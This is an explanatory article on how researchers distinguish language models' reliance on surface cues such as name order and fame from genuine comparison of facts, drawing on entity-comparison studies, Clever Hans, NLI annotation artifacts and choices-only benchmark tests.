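# Brittle pattern matching and comparative reasoning in language models: how to tell them apart

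## What shallow cue reliance and comparative reasoning are

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue the text it is given. People increasingly use these models to choose between options, such as which of two essays is better, which tool an automated assistant should call, or which answer in a multiple-choice exam is right. A correct choice does not reveal how the model reached it. The model may have compared the options on what the question asks about, or it may have reacted to wording that tends to accompany right answers. Researchers want to know which process a model is using because the two agree on most familiar questions but give different answers on unfamiliar ones.

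A model can answer "Which river is longer, the Danube or the Rhine?" by recalling both lengths, about 2,850 kilometres for the Danube and 1,230 for the Rhine, and picking the larger. It could also get the right answer without knowing any geography by picking the river named first. Picking the more famous river would work too, if that is the Danube. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, put questions of this form to ten models and found that order and fame both influenced the answers.

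### The decision rules

Order and fame are surface cues: features of the input that can predict the answer without bearing on why it is right. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on surface cues and fails when they stop matching the right answer. Comparative reasoning means judging each option on what the question asks about and choosing by how the options compare. It has a weak form, independent scoring, and a strong form, relational comparison. Written as rules:

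- Shortcut: choose by g(cues), where g can be any function of the surface cues.
- Independent scoring: give each option its own score, s(question, option), and choose the highest.
- Relational comparison: choose by c(option, other options), so that an option's merit depends on what stands beside it.

A real model may mix these rules, and researchers dispute how sharp the line between them is.

Independent scoring is enough for the rivers, because the Danube's length doesn't depend on which river it is compared with, but other questions require comparing the candidates. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Decision Models Compare Candidates?*, use the median as their example. In the set {2, 5, 8} the median is 5. If the 8 is replaced with a 1, the median becomes 2, although neither the 2 nor the 5 has changed. An independent scorer gives the 2 and the 5 the same scores in both sets,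 so it ranks them the same way both times and must get at least one of the two questions wrong, however much knowledge it has. The same holds when a model has to find the one tool in a list whose function no other tool repeats. Whether a PDF merger is the right answer depends on whether the list contains a second PDF merger.

Li and colleagues tested whether a model that sees all the options together compares them in this strong sense. They trained versions of one small model, some of which read all the options together while others read each option alone. On existing benchmarks of tool and web-page choices, the versions that read each option alone stayed competitive. In one function-selection test, the best of them reached 91.1%, against 93.4% for the best version that read the options together. The versions that read the options together learned to make their scores depend on the rest of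 the set once their training included examples that required it. Many everyday choices therefore need only the weak form of comparison, and a high score on them is poor evidence of the strong form.

The rules make different predictions when an experimenter interferes with the question.

| Rule | Cue and facts favour different options | Same options, new order | One option replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
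| Shortcut | The choice follows the cue and is wrong | The choice can change if the cue is position, and stays put if the cue is fame | The choice changes only if the cues change |
| Independent scoring | The choice follows the facts | No change | The remaining options keep their ranking among themselves |
| Relational comparison | The choice follows the facts | No change | Two remaining options can swap ranks, where the question calls for it |

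These predictions assume that the model's facts are right. If it has incorrectly learned that the Rhine is longer, it will give the wrong answer even if its comparison is sound.

The fame rule works like independent scoring because it gives each river a score (its fame) and picks the highest. It passes both the reordering test and the replacement test. It can be detected only with a question for which fame and length give different answers.

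*Prism-1* (Teng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a theorem about models that give every option a probability, based on two requirements. Order invariance requires that the order in which the options are listed not change their probabilities. Luce's choice axiom requires that adding an option not change the relative odds of the others. A model meets both requirements only if it scores options independently, which means that each option's probability is e^s(option) divided by the sum of e^s over all the options, where each score s depends only on the question and that option. The requirements don't restrict what the score measures, so a model can satisfy both and still score options by how famous they are.

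The theorem also implies that a model that finds medians correctly must violate the choice axiom. Teng and colleagues accept that a new option nearly identical to an existing one might reasonably take most of its share from that option. A change in the answer when an option is added is therefore a fault only if the new option had no bearing on the question. Reordering is a cleaner test, because the order of a list almost never affects which item is right. Teng and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B before any further training, and a single shuffle changed 20% of its answers.

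### Why a shortcut can work for years

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gave the standard account of shortcuts in machine learning in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes to other corners, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to classify the shapes by position rather than appearance.

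The usual way of testing a model could not have caught this. Developers normally split one pool of data at random into training and test sets. Any accidental link between cue and answer in the training set also appears in the test set, so a rule based on location scores as highly as a rule based on shape. Only test data that differ systematically from the training data can distinguish the two rules.

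Outside the laboratory, the link between a cue and the right answer can hold for as long as conditions stay the same. Geirhos and colleagues describe a system that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and combined that with how common pneumonia was there. If the system had been used only in the hospitals it was trained on, the problem might never have been noticed. Many such links also occur naturally. Cows do mostly stand on grass, and as Lehmann and colleagues point out, people remember Mount Everest because it is the tallest mountain. A rule that infers size from fame is right often enough to be worth learning, but it fails on large things that few people have heard of.

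Deliberately mismatching cues and tasks at test time can reveal whether a model relies on a shortcut. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) formalizes this test for models that act on visual input and a written instruction. In training, task A always appears with an irrelevant visual cue A, and task B with cue B, so the cue carries information about the task. The test then pairs task A with cue B and task B with cue A. A robust model carries out the task in the instruction, while a shortcut model carries out the task that the cue accompanied in training. The shortcut rate is the share of test runs in which the model attempts the cue's task. It is more informative than a plain error rate because it counts only the particular error that the shortcut produces, whereas a plain error rate also includes the varied errors of a model that has merely failed to learn the task.

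### Two early cases

The method is much older than neural networks. In the early 1900s a retired Berlin schoolteacher, Wilhelm von Osten, exhibited a horse called Clever Hans that seemed to read, spell and do arithmetic, tapping out its answers with a hoof. A commission of experts looked for trickery in 1904 and found none. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst varied whether the questioner knew the answer and reported the results in *Clever Hans*. The horse correctly tapped the number shown on a card in 98% of trials when the questioner knew it and in 8% when nobody present did. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst another, so that neither man could know the total. Hans got 3 of 31 right, compared with 29 of 31 when the two men repeated the same tests knowing the totals.

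Pfungst used large blinders to control whether Hans could see the questioner. Hans answered 89% of questions correctly when he could and 6% when he could not. The cue was a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners made without noticing as the taps reached the right number. Pfungst then manipulated the cue directly. The horse failed when questioners suppressed the movement, and anyone who made it deliberately could stop the tapping at will. This direct test identified the cue, whereas the blinders had shown only that the answers depended on something in the situation.

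Pfungst's account also shows that a test can mislead if it only partly blocks a cue. Von Osten's first blinders were too small, and in many trials nobody could be sure whether Hans had looked around them. Counting those trials as "blind" would have made it look as if Hans needed no visual signs, a mistake several observers had already made.

A similar problem came to light around 2018 in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a second sentence (the hypothesis) follows from a first (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier, which registers only which words and word pairs occur, on the hypotheses alone. Although the task requires comparing both sentences, the classifier got 67% right on SNLI, a leading dataset, where always giving the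 most common label gets 34%. On a second dataset, MultiNLI, it got about 53%, against 35%.

This happened because the hypotheses were written by paid workers who had to produce contradictions quickly. A quick way to contradict "A woman selling bamboo sticks" is to write that she is *not* taking money for them, so words like "no", "nobody" and "never" became signs of contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues then tested three leading systems that did read both sentences, scoring them separately on the questions the crude classifier had got wrong. The best of the three fell from 86.5% on the whole SNLI test to 72.7% on these harder questions. That is a large drop, but 72.7% is still far more than a system using only the same cues could score, since those cues had failed on every one of these questions. The systems were apparently relying partly on cues and partly on comparing the two sentences.

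The problem has outlasted those systems. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar giveaways in hypotheses written by language models, and *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still puts "not" and "never" at the top of its list of cues for contradiction in SNLI.

### How a language model produces an answer

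Later methods look inside the model, so it helps to know how a model processes text. A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, adds one to the text, and repeats the process. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) explains how the model gets from the tokens to these probabilities. Each token enters as a list of numbers, which a stack of layers then revises. The intermediate numbers are the model's activations. Within each layer, several attention heads work in parallel, each mixing information from other tokens into the current one according to relevance. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", a head can carry information from "class" to "it".

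Researchers commonly get a choice from a model by listing the options under letters and reading the probabilities of "A", "B" and so on as the next token. When the model computes these probabilities, its attention heads can use the whole list, including the order of the options and their letters. The model's architecture therefore allows any of the rules above, and researchers have to study the trained model to learn which it follows.

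A model can also produce a chain of thought, which is text it writes on the way to its answer. A reasoning model is one whose developers have trained it further to write such text routinely. Because each new token becomes part of the input for the next, a chain of thought lets a model solve problems with many dependent steps that a single pass through the layers cannot handle. For the rivers, a model could write down one length, then the other, then its answer, though the answer might not actually depend on the lengths it wrote.

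### What "genuine" reasoning can mean

Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes reasoning as reaching a sound conclusion through intermediate steps that follow logically from each other. It notes that a team at Apple called what reasoning models do an "illusion of thinking", and that such models went on to win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and, in May 2026, to solve a famous open problem in mathematics. Since these successes are not in doubt, people who still ask whether the reasoning is "genuine" must mean something other than success. In practice, they mean at least three different things.

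Some researchers use "genuine reasoning" to mean robust performance, where a model's answers stay right under changes that should make no difference. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) accordingly scores consistency across logically equivalent wordings and stability under minor changes, each separately from accuracy, which it also scores. Højer (2025) gives an exact version in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, in which any change that preserves the logic of a prompt should shift the model's output probabilities by no more than some small amount ε. This sense of reasoning is the easiest to test because the test needs only the model's answers.

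Others count something as reasoning only if the right internal process produces it. Millière and Buckner draw on the philosopher Nicholas Shea's distinction between processes that depend on specific content and processes that don't. Completing "Curiosity killed the" with "cat" depends on those particular words, while inferring q from "p" and "if p then q" works the same way whatever p and q are about, and so does picking the larger of two numbers. Højer argues that language models lack processes of the second kind and are statistical pattern matchers, because their training rewards them for matching the text they learn from and nothing in it enforces logical rules. He describes a model mathematically as a fixed mapping from a limited stretch of text to probabilities for the next token. That description is accurate, but it would also fit a program that looks up two river lengths and subtracts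 them, so it doesn't show which kind of process a model uses.

Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for inferring that a model does nothing but predict tokens because it was trained to predict them. They cite a small model, trained on simple computer programs, that at first relied on shallow tricks but later learned a general procedure for tracing a variable's value, whatever the variable's name. This shows that a model can learn such a procedure, but not that a chatbot uses one when it compares rivers. In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, Kempt and Lavie (2026) instead broaden the definition of reasoning to include imitating the way people think out loud, testing the results and trying again. They consider this form of reasoning brittle and lacking in common sense.

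A model can have the right process for a task without being robust. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that language models contain a general mechanism for syllogisms, but that knowledge about the world, stored elsewhere in the model, can override it and produce a wrong answer when the valid conclusion sounds false.

The third meaning is that the answer responds to the right reasons. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed the idea of reasons-responsiveness, and *Against Coercion* (2026) applies it to AI systems. Suppose someone tells a model to answer from a fictional atlas in which the Rhine is 4,000 kilometres long and the Danube's length is unchanged. If the answer switches to the Rhine, but does not switch when only the order of the names changes, it is responding to length. On Paul Boghossian's stricter account of inference, a reasoner must also take the premises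 to justify the conclusion, which seems to require beliefs. By that standard, Millière and Buckner consider the case for reasoning in language models tenuous. *Against Coercion* sets a much lower standard, and holds that current models arguably show some reasons-responsiveness already. Its weak version requires only that the system recognise a sufficient reason to do otherwise in at least some alternative situation and act on it there, so a model that took the shortcut nine times in ten could still qualify.

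## Comparing two things: when models ignore the numbers they know

A model that picks the Rhine over the Danube as the longer river may not have learned the two lengths, or it may have learned them but failed to use them. To tell these failures apart, Lehmann and colleagues asked each model to compare two things and, in separate prompts, to give the number for each. If a model gives a greater length for the Danube but still picks the Rhine, missing knowledge of the lengths can't explain the mistake.

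### The questions and the scores

The questions cover ten attributes from Wikidata, a public database that volunteers edit: atomic numbers, building heights, city populations, country populations, mountain elevations, chilli pepper heat, social media followings, river lengths, stadium capacities and university enrolments. For most attributes, the researchers used the 1,000 or so items with the most page views. They sorted the items by value, split the list in half and paired each item with one random item from each half, so that the pairs included near-ties as well as easy contrasts.

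The researchers gave the models twelve prompts for each pair, using three wordings to ask for the larger item and three to ask for the smaller, each with the names in both orders. To get a model's own numbers, they asked it for each item's value in three wordings and kept its most confident answer. The ten models came from the openly available Llama, OLMo, Qwen and Mistral families and had between 1 and 32 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. In the main experiment, the models answered without a chain of thought.

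Lehmann and colleagues calculated three scores from the answers:

- Pairwise accuracy is the share of choices that match the true ranking.
- Internal consistency is the share of choices that match the ranking given by the model's own numbers.
- Numerical accuracy is the share of questions for which the model's own numbers put the two items in the true order.

Numerical accuracy measures only whether the model's numbers put the two things in the right order. A model that gives the Danube's length as 2,000 kilometres and the Rhine's as 1,900 gets full credit for that pair because the Danube is longer, even though both figures are wrong.

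Numerical accuracy was well above pairwise accuracy, so the models would have done better by comparing the numbers they gave. The smallest models barely beat guessing on the comparisons. Pairwise accuracy rose with size, but numerical accuracy did not always rise. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B ranked items by number better than some much bigger models, yet did poorly when asked to compare items directly, even though they had the knowledge to do so.

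Some of this gap may come from the scoring. When a reply contained several numbers, the researchers kept the one nearest the truth, because models sometimes mentioned a year as well. This inflates numerical accuracy. Wikidata also contains errors. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026), which tested models on river lengths, found the Chicago River listed at 1.6 miles in Wikidata and 156 in Wikipedia. Internal consistency was also low, and it is largely unaffected by such errors because it compares a model's choice with the model's own numbers.

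### Separating the cues from the facts

Lehmann and colleagues measured three surface cues that might explain a model's choice when the numbers don't. These were each name's fame, measured by page views, the order of the names in the prompt, and co-occurrence, meaning how much a name tends to appear near words like "longest". They estimated co-occurrence with word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place words from similar contexts close together. In these embeddings, the Mystic River is closer to words for great length than the Bega River is, although the researchers' data put the Mystic at 113 kilometres and the Bega at 256.

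In natural data, these cues correlate with the correct answer. The larger item was also the more famous one in 61% of the river pairs and 68% of the country pairs. (For chemical elements the figure was only 24%, because familiar ones such as hydrogen and carbon are light.) A model that actually compared lengths would therefore often pick the more famous river and appear to be relying on fame. Fame also correlates with what models know. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* found that models' relative errors on river length were smaller for popular rivers.

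To pull these apart, Lehmann and colleagues gave every question four yes-or-no labels:

- Is the larger item the more famous one?
- Does the prompt name the larger item first?
- Is the larger item closer to the words for large size?
- Do the model's own numbers rank the pair correctly?

Four labels make 16 possible combinations. For each wording of the question, the researchers found the combination with the fewest examples and drew that many at random from each of the others. In the resulting subset, each label is true for half the examples (balanced), and knowing one label gives no information about the rest (orthogonal). If accuracy differs between questions where the more famous item is larger and questions where it isn't, the difference can't be due to order, co-occurrence or the model's knowledge.

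The subset left out most of the data. For Qwen3-32B, it kept 3,872 of 18,322 river prompts and just 90 of 4,704 country prompts, presumably because a model of that size rarely ranks countries wrongly. Ninety is not a multiple of 16, so the country prompts can't have been exactly balanced.

### How much each cue matters

The measure of a cue's effect is the risk ratio, which comes from epidemiology:

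RR = P(correct answer | label true) / P(correct answer | label false)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers 800 questions in which the larger river is the more famous one and gets 480 right, or 60%. On another 800, in which the larger river is the less famous one, it gets 400 right, or 50%. The risk ratio for fame is 60/50 = 1.2. A ratio of 1 would mean that fame made no difference. The same ten-point gain from 80% to 90% would give a ratio of only 1.125. Because the ratio depends on a model's starting accuracy, the researchers warn against comparing ratios between models.

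Order was the strongest of the three cues for every model. For Qwen3-1.7B, its ratio was close to 2, so the model was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position it favoured. The ratios were about 1.1 to 1.25 for fame and about 1.05 to 1.15 for co-occurrence. The ratio for the model's own numbers grew with model size, reaching about 1.5 in the largest models. In most small and mid-sized models, the order of the names mattered more than whether the model had the facts right.

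The evidence on order is the firmest because the researchers controlled the order and asked about every pair in both orders. No hidden property of the rivers can explain a choice that changes when the names swap places. The researchers couldn't assign fame, and famous rivers may differ from obscure ones in unmeasured ways. To gauge that risk, they calculated an E-value, RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)), which is how strongly a hidden factor would have to be linked to both the cue and the correct answers to explain the effect away. An RR of 1.1 gives an E-value of about 1.43, so a fairly modest hidden factor could account for the weaker fame effects.

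The models seem to have treated fame as a sign of size, so the fame effect is probably not just a habit of naming the better-known item. The correct answer was the smaller item in half the wordings, so fame would help a model with that habit on one half of the questions and hurt it on the other, but the ratios were above 1 over both halves.

### Predicting choices from the cues alone

Lehmann and colleagues then asked how well they could predict a model's choices without knowing its numbers. They used logistic regression, a standard formula for the probability of a yes-or-no outcome:

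log-odds of choosing the first item = b₀ + b₁ × (first item is more famous) + b₂ × (first item is closer to the words for large size)

The constant b₀ represents position bias, since it raises or lowers the chance that the model picks the first item, whatever the items are. The researchers fitted the formula separately for each model, wording and attribute, and tested it on questions they hadn't used for fitting. They compared it with a rule that predicts the choice that follows from the model's own numbers.

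For the smallest models, the cues predicted the choices better than the numbers did. For larger models, the numbers became more predictive, although the cues remained competitive. The comparison slightly favors the cues, because the regression learns from a model's past choices while the number rule has nothing to fit. Even so, the cues correctly predicted an average of only 59% of Llama3-1B's choices and 70% of OLMo2-7B's, compared with 50% for guessing. The numbers and cues left much of the smallest model's behavior unexplained.

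Each question has two predictions, so every choice falls into one of four cases. The table sorts made-up answers about the Mystic and the Bega, for a model whose own numbers correctly imply that the Bega is longer. The regression's prediction varies because the names appear in different orders.

| Case | Numbers favour | Cues predict | Model picks | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Numbers only | Bega | Mystic | Bega | Numerical comparison |
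| 2. Both | Bega | Bega | Bega | Either one |
| 3. Cues only | Bega | Mystic | Mystic | Surface cues |
| 4. Neither | Bega | Bega | Mystic | Noise or an unmeasured cue |

The smallest models made more "cues only" choices (those that only the cues predicted) than "numbers only" choices, while the large models did the reverse. The "numbers only" choices were usually right, and the "cues only" choices were usually wrong. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B did poorly because they often followed the cues even when their numbers were good.

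"Neither" was rare, and Lehmann and colleagues conclude that random behaviour and other heuristics play only a small part. That conclusion is weaker than it looks because each question has only two possible answers, so whenever the two predictions differ, any choice matches one of them. If the predictions agreed on half of the questions, a model that answered by coin flip would match neither prediction only 25% of the time.

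The "both" case is ambiguous, so the researchers reran its questions with the names swapped. In almost every model, about 30% of these questions moved to "numbers only" because the model kept its choice although the cues now pointed the other way. Small and mid-sized models often changed their answer when the order changed, so position had been enough to override the numbers. In the larger models, about half of the questions stayed ambiguous after the swap.

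### Why larger models do better

Larger models tended to follow their numbers when the two numbers were farther apart, closer to the truth, and more consistent from one wording to another. Lehmann and colleagues compared the "numbers only" questions with the "cues only" questions using Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread within each group. For the difference between a model's two stated numbers (on a logarithmic scale), d rose from about 0.04 in the 1-billion-parameter models to about 0.79 at 32 billion. Small models showed almost no such pattern and followed the cues even where their numbers were good.

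This behaviour is sensible because rough knowledge of length is enough to rank the Danube above the Rhine, but nearly useless for comparing two rivers of 73 and 76 kilometres. In the second case, guessing by fame loses little accuracy. Lehmann and colleagues describe the larger models as choosing strategically between numbers and heuristics, and see this as a form of "meta-cognitive capability".

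A simpler process would produce the same pattern. If a model adds up the evidence from its numbers and from the cues, the cues will override the numbers only when the numbers are close, even if the model never judges how reliable its knowledge is. Measurement error could also contribute, since a poor estimate of what the model believes can make a choice seem to contradict its numbers.

Newer models do seem to add up evidence in this way when they compare quantities with units. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" and tried to predict how strongly each model preferred one side. For metric lengths in Qwen3-4B, two crude cues, which side has the larger numeral and which has the larger unit, accounted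 for 82% of the variation, while the true difference in length accounted for 69%. When the two lengths were within a factor of about 1.6 of each other, the cues accounted for 76% and the true difference for 2%. Shifting the activations that carried these cues also shifted the answers. So even a model that uses the numbers may not be comparing the quantities they stand for.

### Where the shortcuts come from

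Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, studied the same kind of question over the course of training. They used the OLMo-2 models, whose developers have published the training text and many intermediate versions. This let the researchers count how often each name had appeared instead of estimating fame from page views. France appears 211.5 million times in that text and Brazil 67.3 million times, though Brazil is about 15 times larger. At each stage, the researchers predicted the model's choices from the ratio of mentions, the position of the names and the ratio of the true values. They measured the importance of each factor by how much accuracy the prediction lost without it.

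On country size, all four models first picked the more frequent name, then picked by position. The models with 1 and 7 billion parameters never moved beyond picking by position. The 13-billion model began to follow the true areas after about 1 trillion tokens of training, and the 32-billion model after about 400 billion. Early on, the 32-billion model leaned towards the more frequent name even in most tasks that asked for the smaller item, where that name is usually wrong. The early preference for frequent names therefore can't have come from partial knowledge of the facts.

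To find the cause, Chan and colleagues trained much smaller models, of 163 million parameters, on ordinary text mixed with solved comparisons such as "the larger country is". When these comparisons made up 0.01% of the data or less, the models never stopped answering by position. At 0.1% they went through all three phases, and at 1% they went straight from frequency to the right answers. Using text that mentioned all countries about equally often weakened the frequency phase and sped up learning. In another run, the researchers held back a fifth of the country pairs, and the model still learned to answer those pairs by true area. So it had not just memorised pairs, though it could have learned a single score for each country, which is all that independent scoring needs.

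In these experiments, "ignoring the numbers" means that a small model can learn to state a country's area without learning to use it in a comparison. Ordinary text may contain too few comparisons to teach a small model the connection. The causal evidence comes only from the tiny models, and the 32-billion-parameter model still used shortcuts for some comparisons. At the end of the main stage of its training, it picked the right country in both orders for 78% of pairs. When asked which university had more students, it picked whichever came first for 37% of pairs.

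### Letting the model think first

Lehmann and colleagues also let the three Qwen3 models write a chain of thought of up to 1,024 tokens. Pairwise accuracy rose by 5 to 9 percentage points, and internal consistency rose by almost the same amount. In the balanced subset, the effects of all three cues became negligible in the 8- and 32-billion-parameter models, but Qwen3-1.7B still depended heavily on order.

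If a model writes down both numbers and compares them, its answer should match those numbers almost every time, but this wasn't true of any of the three models. The researchers read a sample of the reasoning and found several causes. Some replies skipped the reasoning, and others based their answer on something other than the numbers. In many, the model seemed to settle on an answer first and then produce numbers to support it, which makes written reasoning doubtful evidence in general.

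Sometimes the model's numbers changed between questions. When asked directly for lengths, Qwen3-32B put the Breg, a headstream of the Danube, at 120 kilometres and Croatia's Krka at 76. When asked which was shorter, it wrote that the Breg might be around 30 kilometres and the Krka around 70, and chose the Breg. That answer is correct (the true lengths are 49 and 73 kilometres) and fits the numbers in the reasoning, but it counts as inconsistent because it contradicts the model's earlier numbers. Part of the measured inconsistency is therefore a flaw in the measurement. In the same chain of thought, the model also reasoned that the Krka was probably longer because it is famous for its waterfalls, so it's unclear what decided the answer.

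### Did the model use the number?

Conversely, a model's choice can agree with the numbers it knows without depending on them. Lehmann and colleagues looked only at answers, which they acknowledge as a limitation. To show that a model uses a number, researchers have to change the number inside the model and see whether its choice changes.

El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, had already done this for questions like "Was Cristiano born before Messi?" They found a direction in the activations along which people's birth years vary, and pushed the activations for the second name along it. In three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, this changed the answers more often than a push in a random direction did, when applied in roughly the first half of the layers. These models' comparisons therefore depended on something in the activations that carries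 birth years. But the measure counted every changed answer, whether or not the change fit the new birth year. For latitudes, which the main model compared at little better than chance, the push changed answers only slightly more often than a random one.

It is also hard to change one attribute without affecting others. *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models* (2025) describes side effects of this kind in earlier work and warns that a measurement of a place's population may pick up its area. A model might then compare countries by some general measure of size. Its choices would mostly agree with the populations it states, and the three measured cues would not reveal the substitution. Chan and colleagues found some evidence against this when they tried related attributes such as population and GDP as predictors of choices about area. Frequency,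 position and true value gave the best fit. Wording can also act as a cue. *More or Less Wrong* (2025) found that putting "more" into a comparison problem makes models answer "more" more often, even when that is wrong, and that a chain of thought only partly removes the effect.

A model can even represent the right comparison internally and still give the wrong answer. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked models questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?", which require no recall because both numbers are in the prompt. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read information from a model's activations, to tell which number was larger. The probes were right more than 93% of the time in seven open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models' own answers were right 50% to 70% of the time, and two models nearly always chose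 the second number. Unlike the models, the probes had been trained on the task. After similar training, the models' average accuracy rose from 57% to 92%.

GPT-4.1, a much larger model, scored 94% on the same questions without a chain of thought. Lehmann and colleagues tested no models of that size, so their percentages can't be applied to the frontier models of late 2026. Those models may still lack many of the numbers. In *NaijaFacts* (2026), Claude Opus 5 correctly answered 95.8% of questions about the culture of African countries but only 26.0% of questions about their statistics. The test did not include comparisons, and a rough figure is often enough to rank two countries. But the larger models in Lehmann and colleagues' experiment relied on cues most often when their numbers were poor.

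## Answering from the options alone

Lehmann and colleagues measured three cues chosen in advance. A multiple-choice exam may also contain cues that nobody has thought to list, such as more careful wording in the right answers. The choices-only test checks for all of them at once. The experimenter deletes the question and asks the model to choose from the options alone. With four options, random guessing gets 25% right. The majority baseline, the score for always giving the letter that is most often correct, is slightly higher. A model that reliably beats both must be using information in the options, unless it remembers the exam.

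Researchers long treated above-chance accuracy from the options alone as proof of shortcuts. The argument came from natural language inference, where simple classifiers beat chance on the hypotheses alone even though they could not infer the missing premise. A large language model might be able to infer the missing question from the options. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran et al., 2026) gives the example of a question whose options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model could choose the can because it is the only drink. It could also guess from the list that the question is about recycling, and choose the can because people recycle cans. Both methods give the right answer, but the second uses the knowledge that the question tests.

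### The first experiments with language models

In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four open models (Llama 2, Falcon, Mixtral and Phi-2) only the answer options from three benchmarks. The benchmarks were ARC (school science), MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and HellaSwag (choosing the most sensible continuation of a short text). The models beat the majority baseline in 11 of the 12 model-benchmark combinations. The largest gain was Llama 2's on HellaSwag, where it got 58.5% right, about 33 points above the baseline. People wrote HellaSwag's right answers and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may have given the answers away.

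The researchers tested three explanations. The first was that the models had memorised the exams. To check this, the researchers showed the models each question with four copies of the right answer, four blank options, or no options at all, so that only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well. The models beat the baseline only once, and barely. This check would miss a model that remembered the words of the right answer but not its letter.

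Another explanation was that models find some options likely regardless of the other options. To test this, the researchers showed each option alone, still without the question, and asked whether it was true or false. If a model called two options true and one of them was right, it got half a point, as if it had guessed between them. On ARC and MMLU, models scored lower this way than when they saw all four options together, so they also seemed to use relations between the options. On HellaSwag, though, Mixtral and Phi-2 did better with the options shown one at a time.

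This experiment resembles the contrast between independent scoring and relational comparison, but it underestimates independent scoring. A model that strongly favours one option and weakly favours another will call both true and lose half a point, even though choosing the option with the highest score would have got the question right. Relations between options can also serve as shortcuts. If three options are odd numbers and the fourth is even, a model may choose the even one. Its choice depends on the other options, as in relational comparison, but whether a number is even may be irrelevant to the question.

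The last explanation was that models guess the missing question. The researchers had each model write a question to fit the options and then answer it. On ARC and MMLU, this gave about the same accuracy as the choices-only test, and in 11 of 12 cases the model's own question helped more than an unrelated one. They then read 50 examples in which Llama 2 had reached the right ARC answer this way. In 43 of them, one of the options answered the guessed question, and 42% of those 43 questions meant the same as the original. When Llama 2 had reached a wrong answer, none of its guessed questions meant the same as the original.

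Similar accuracy doesn't show that a model guesses the question without being asked, so Balepur and colleagues checked whether the two methods succeeded on the same questions. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.32. Guessing the question may explain part of the success, but much of it must have another cause.

*No Question, No Passage, No Problem* removed both the passage and the question from reading-comprehension tests, and commercial models still beat the majority baseline on five benchmarks. Two deliberate strategies, discarding options one by one and inventing a passage to justify an option, gave accuracy close to the choices-only test. The paper treats this similarity as a sign of genuine reasoning, but the same caution applies here, because two methods can earn the same score by getting different questions right.

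### Reasoning models without the question

When a model writes out its reasoning, researchers can examine that reasoning as well as the answer. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025; revised version at ACL, July 2026) tested 12 models on 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and the graduate-level SuperGPQA. Each model answered with and without seeing the question, and with and without reasoning first.

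All 12 models scored well above chance without seeing the questions, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Reasoning improved choices-only accuracy in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. When the question was included, reasoning improved accuracy in 25 combinations according to the revised paper's results section, or 27 according to its introduction. The gains without the question were also small. On ARC, GPT-5 Mini rose from 46.4% to 52.9%, while Command R fell from 45.3% to 44.4%. Longer reasoning added little, but it should have helped more if choices-only success came mainly from long chains of deduction.

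To see what the models were doing, one researcher read 180 chains of thought that Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and a Qwen3 model wrote when given only the answer choices to ARC questions, and labelled the strategy or strategies in each. A second researcher independently labelled 20 of the chains and agreed 93% of the time.

| Strategy | What the model writes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | What it knows about an option | It is a universal truth that living things need energy |
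| Elimination | Why an option is false | Spiders eat insects, not grass |
| Naming patterns | What some of the options have in common | Three of these are non-renewable resources |
| Guessing the question | What the question probably asks | It must be about getting reliable results |
| Shallow cue | A hint unrelated to the subject | 1.5 is the "messiest" number |

Balepur and colleagues consider only the shallow cues a problem, because the other four strategies use skills that exams normally test. When a model guessed the question from the options and then chose correctly, its guess matched the original question in 83% of ARC cases, compared with 9% when it chose wrongly. On MMLU, the figures were 77% and 13%.

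The gap doesn't establish that guessing the question produced the right answers. A model might pick an option because of a shallow cue and then invent a question to fit it. If that option happened to be right, the invented question would be more likely to match the original. The researchers also fitted a regression to see which strategies were associated with success, and on ARC, guessing a question made no detectable difference.

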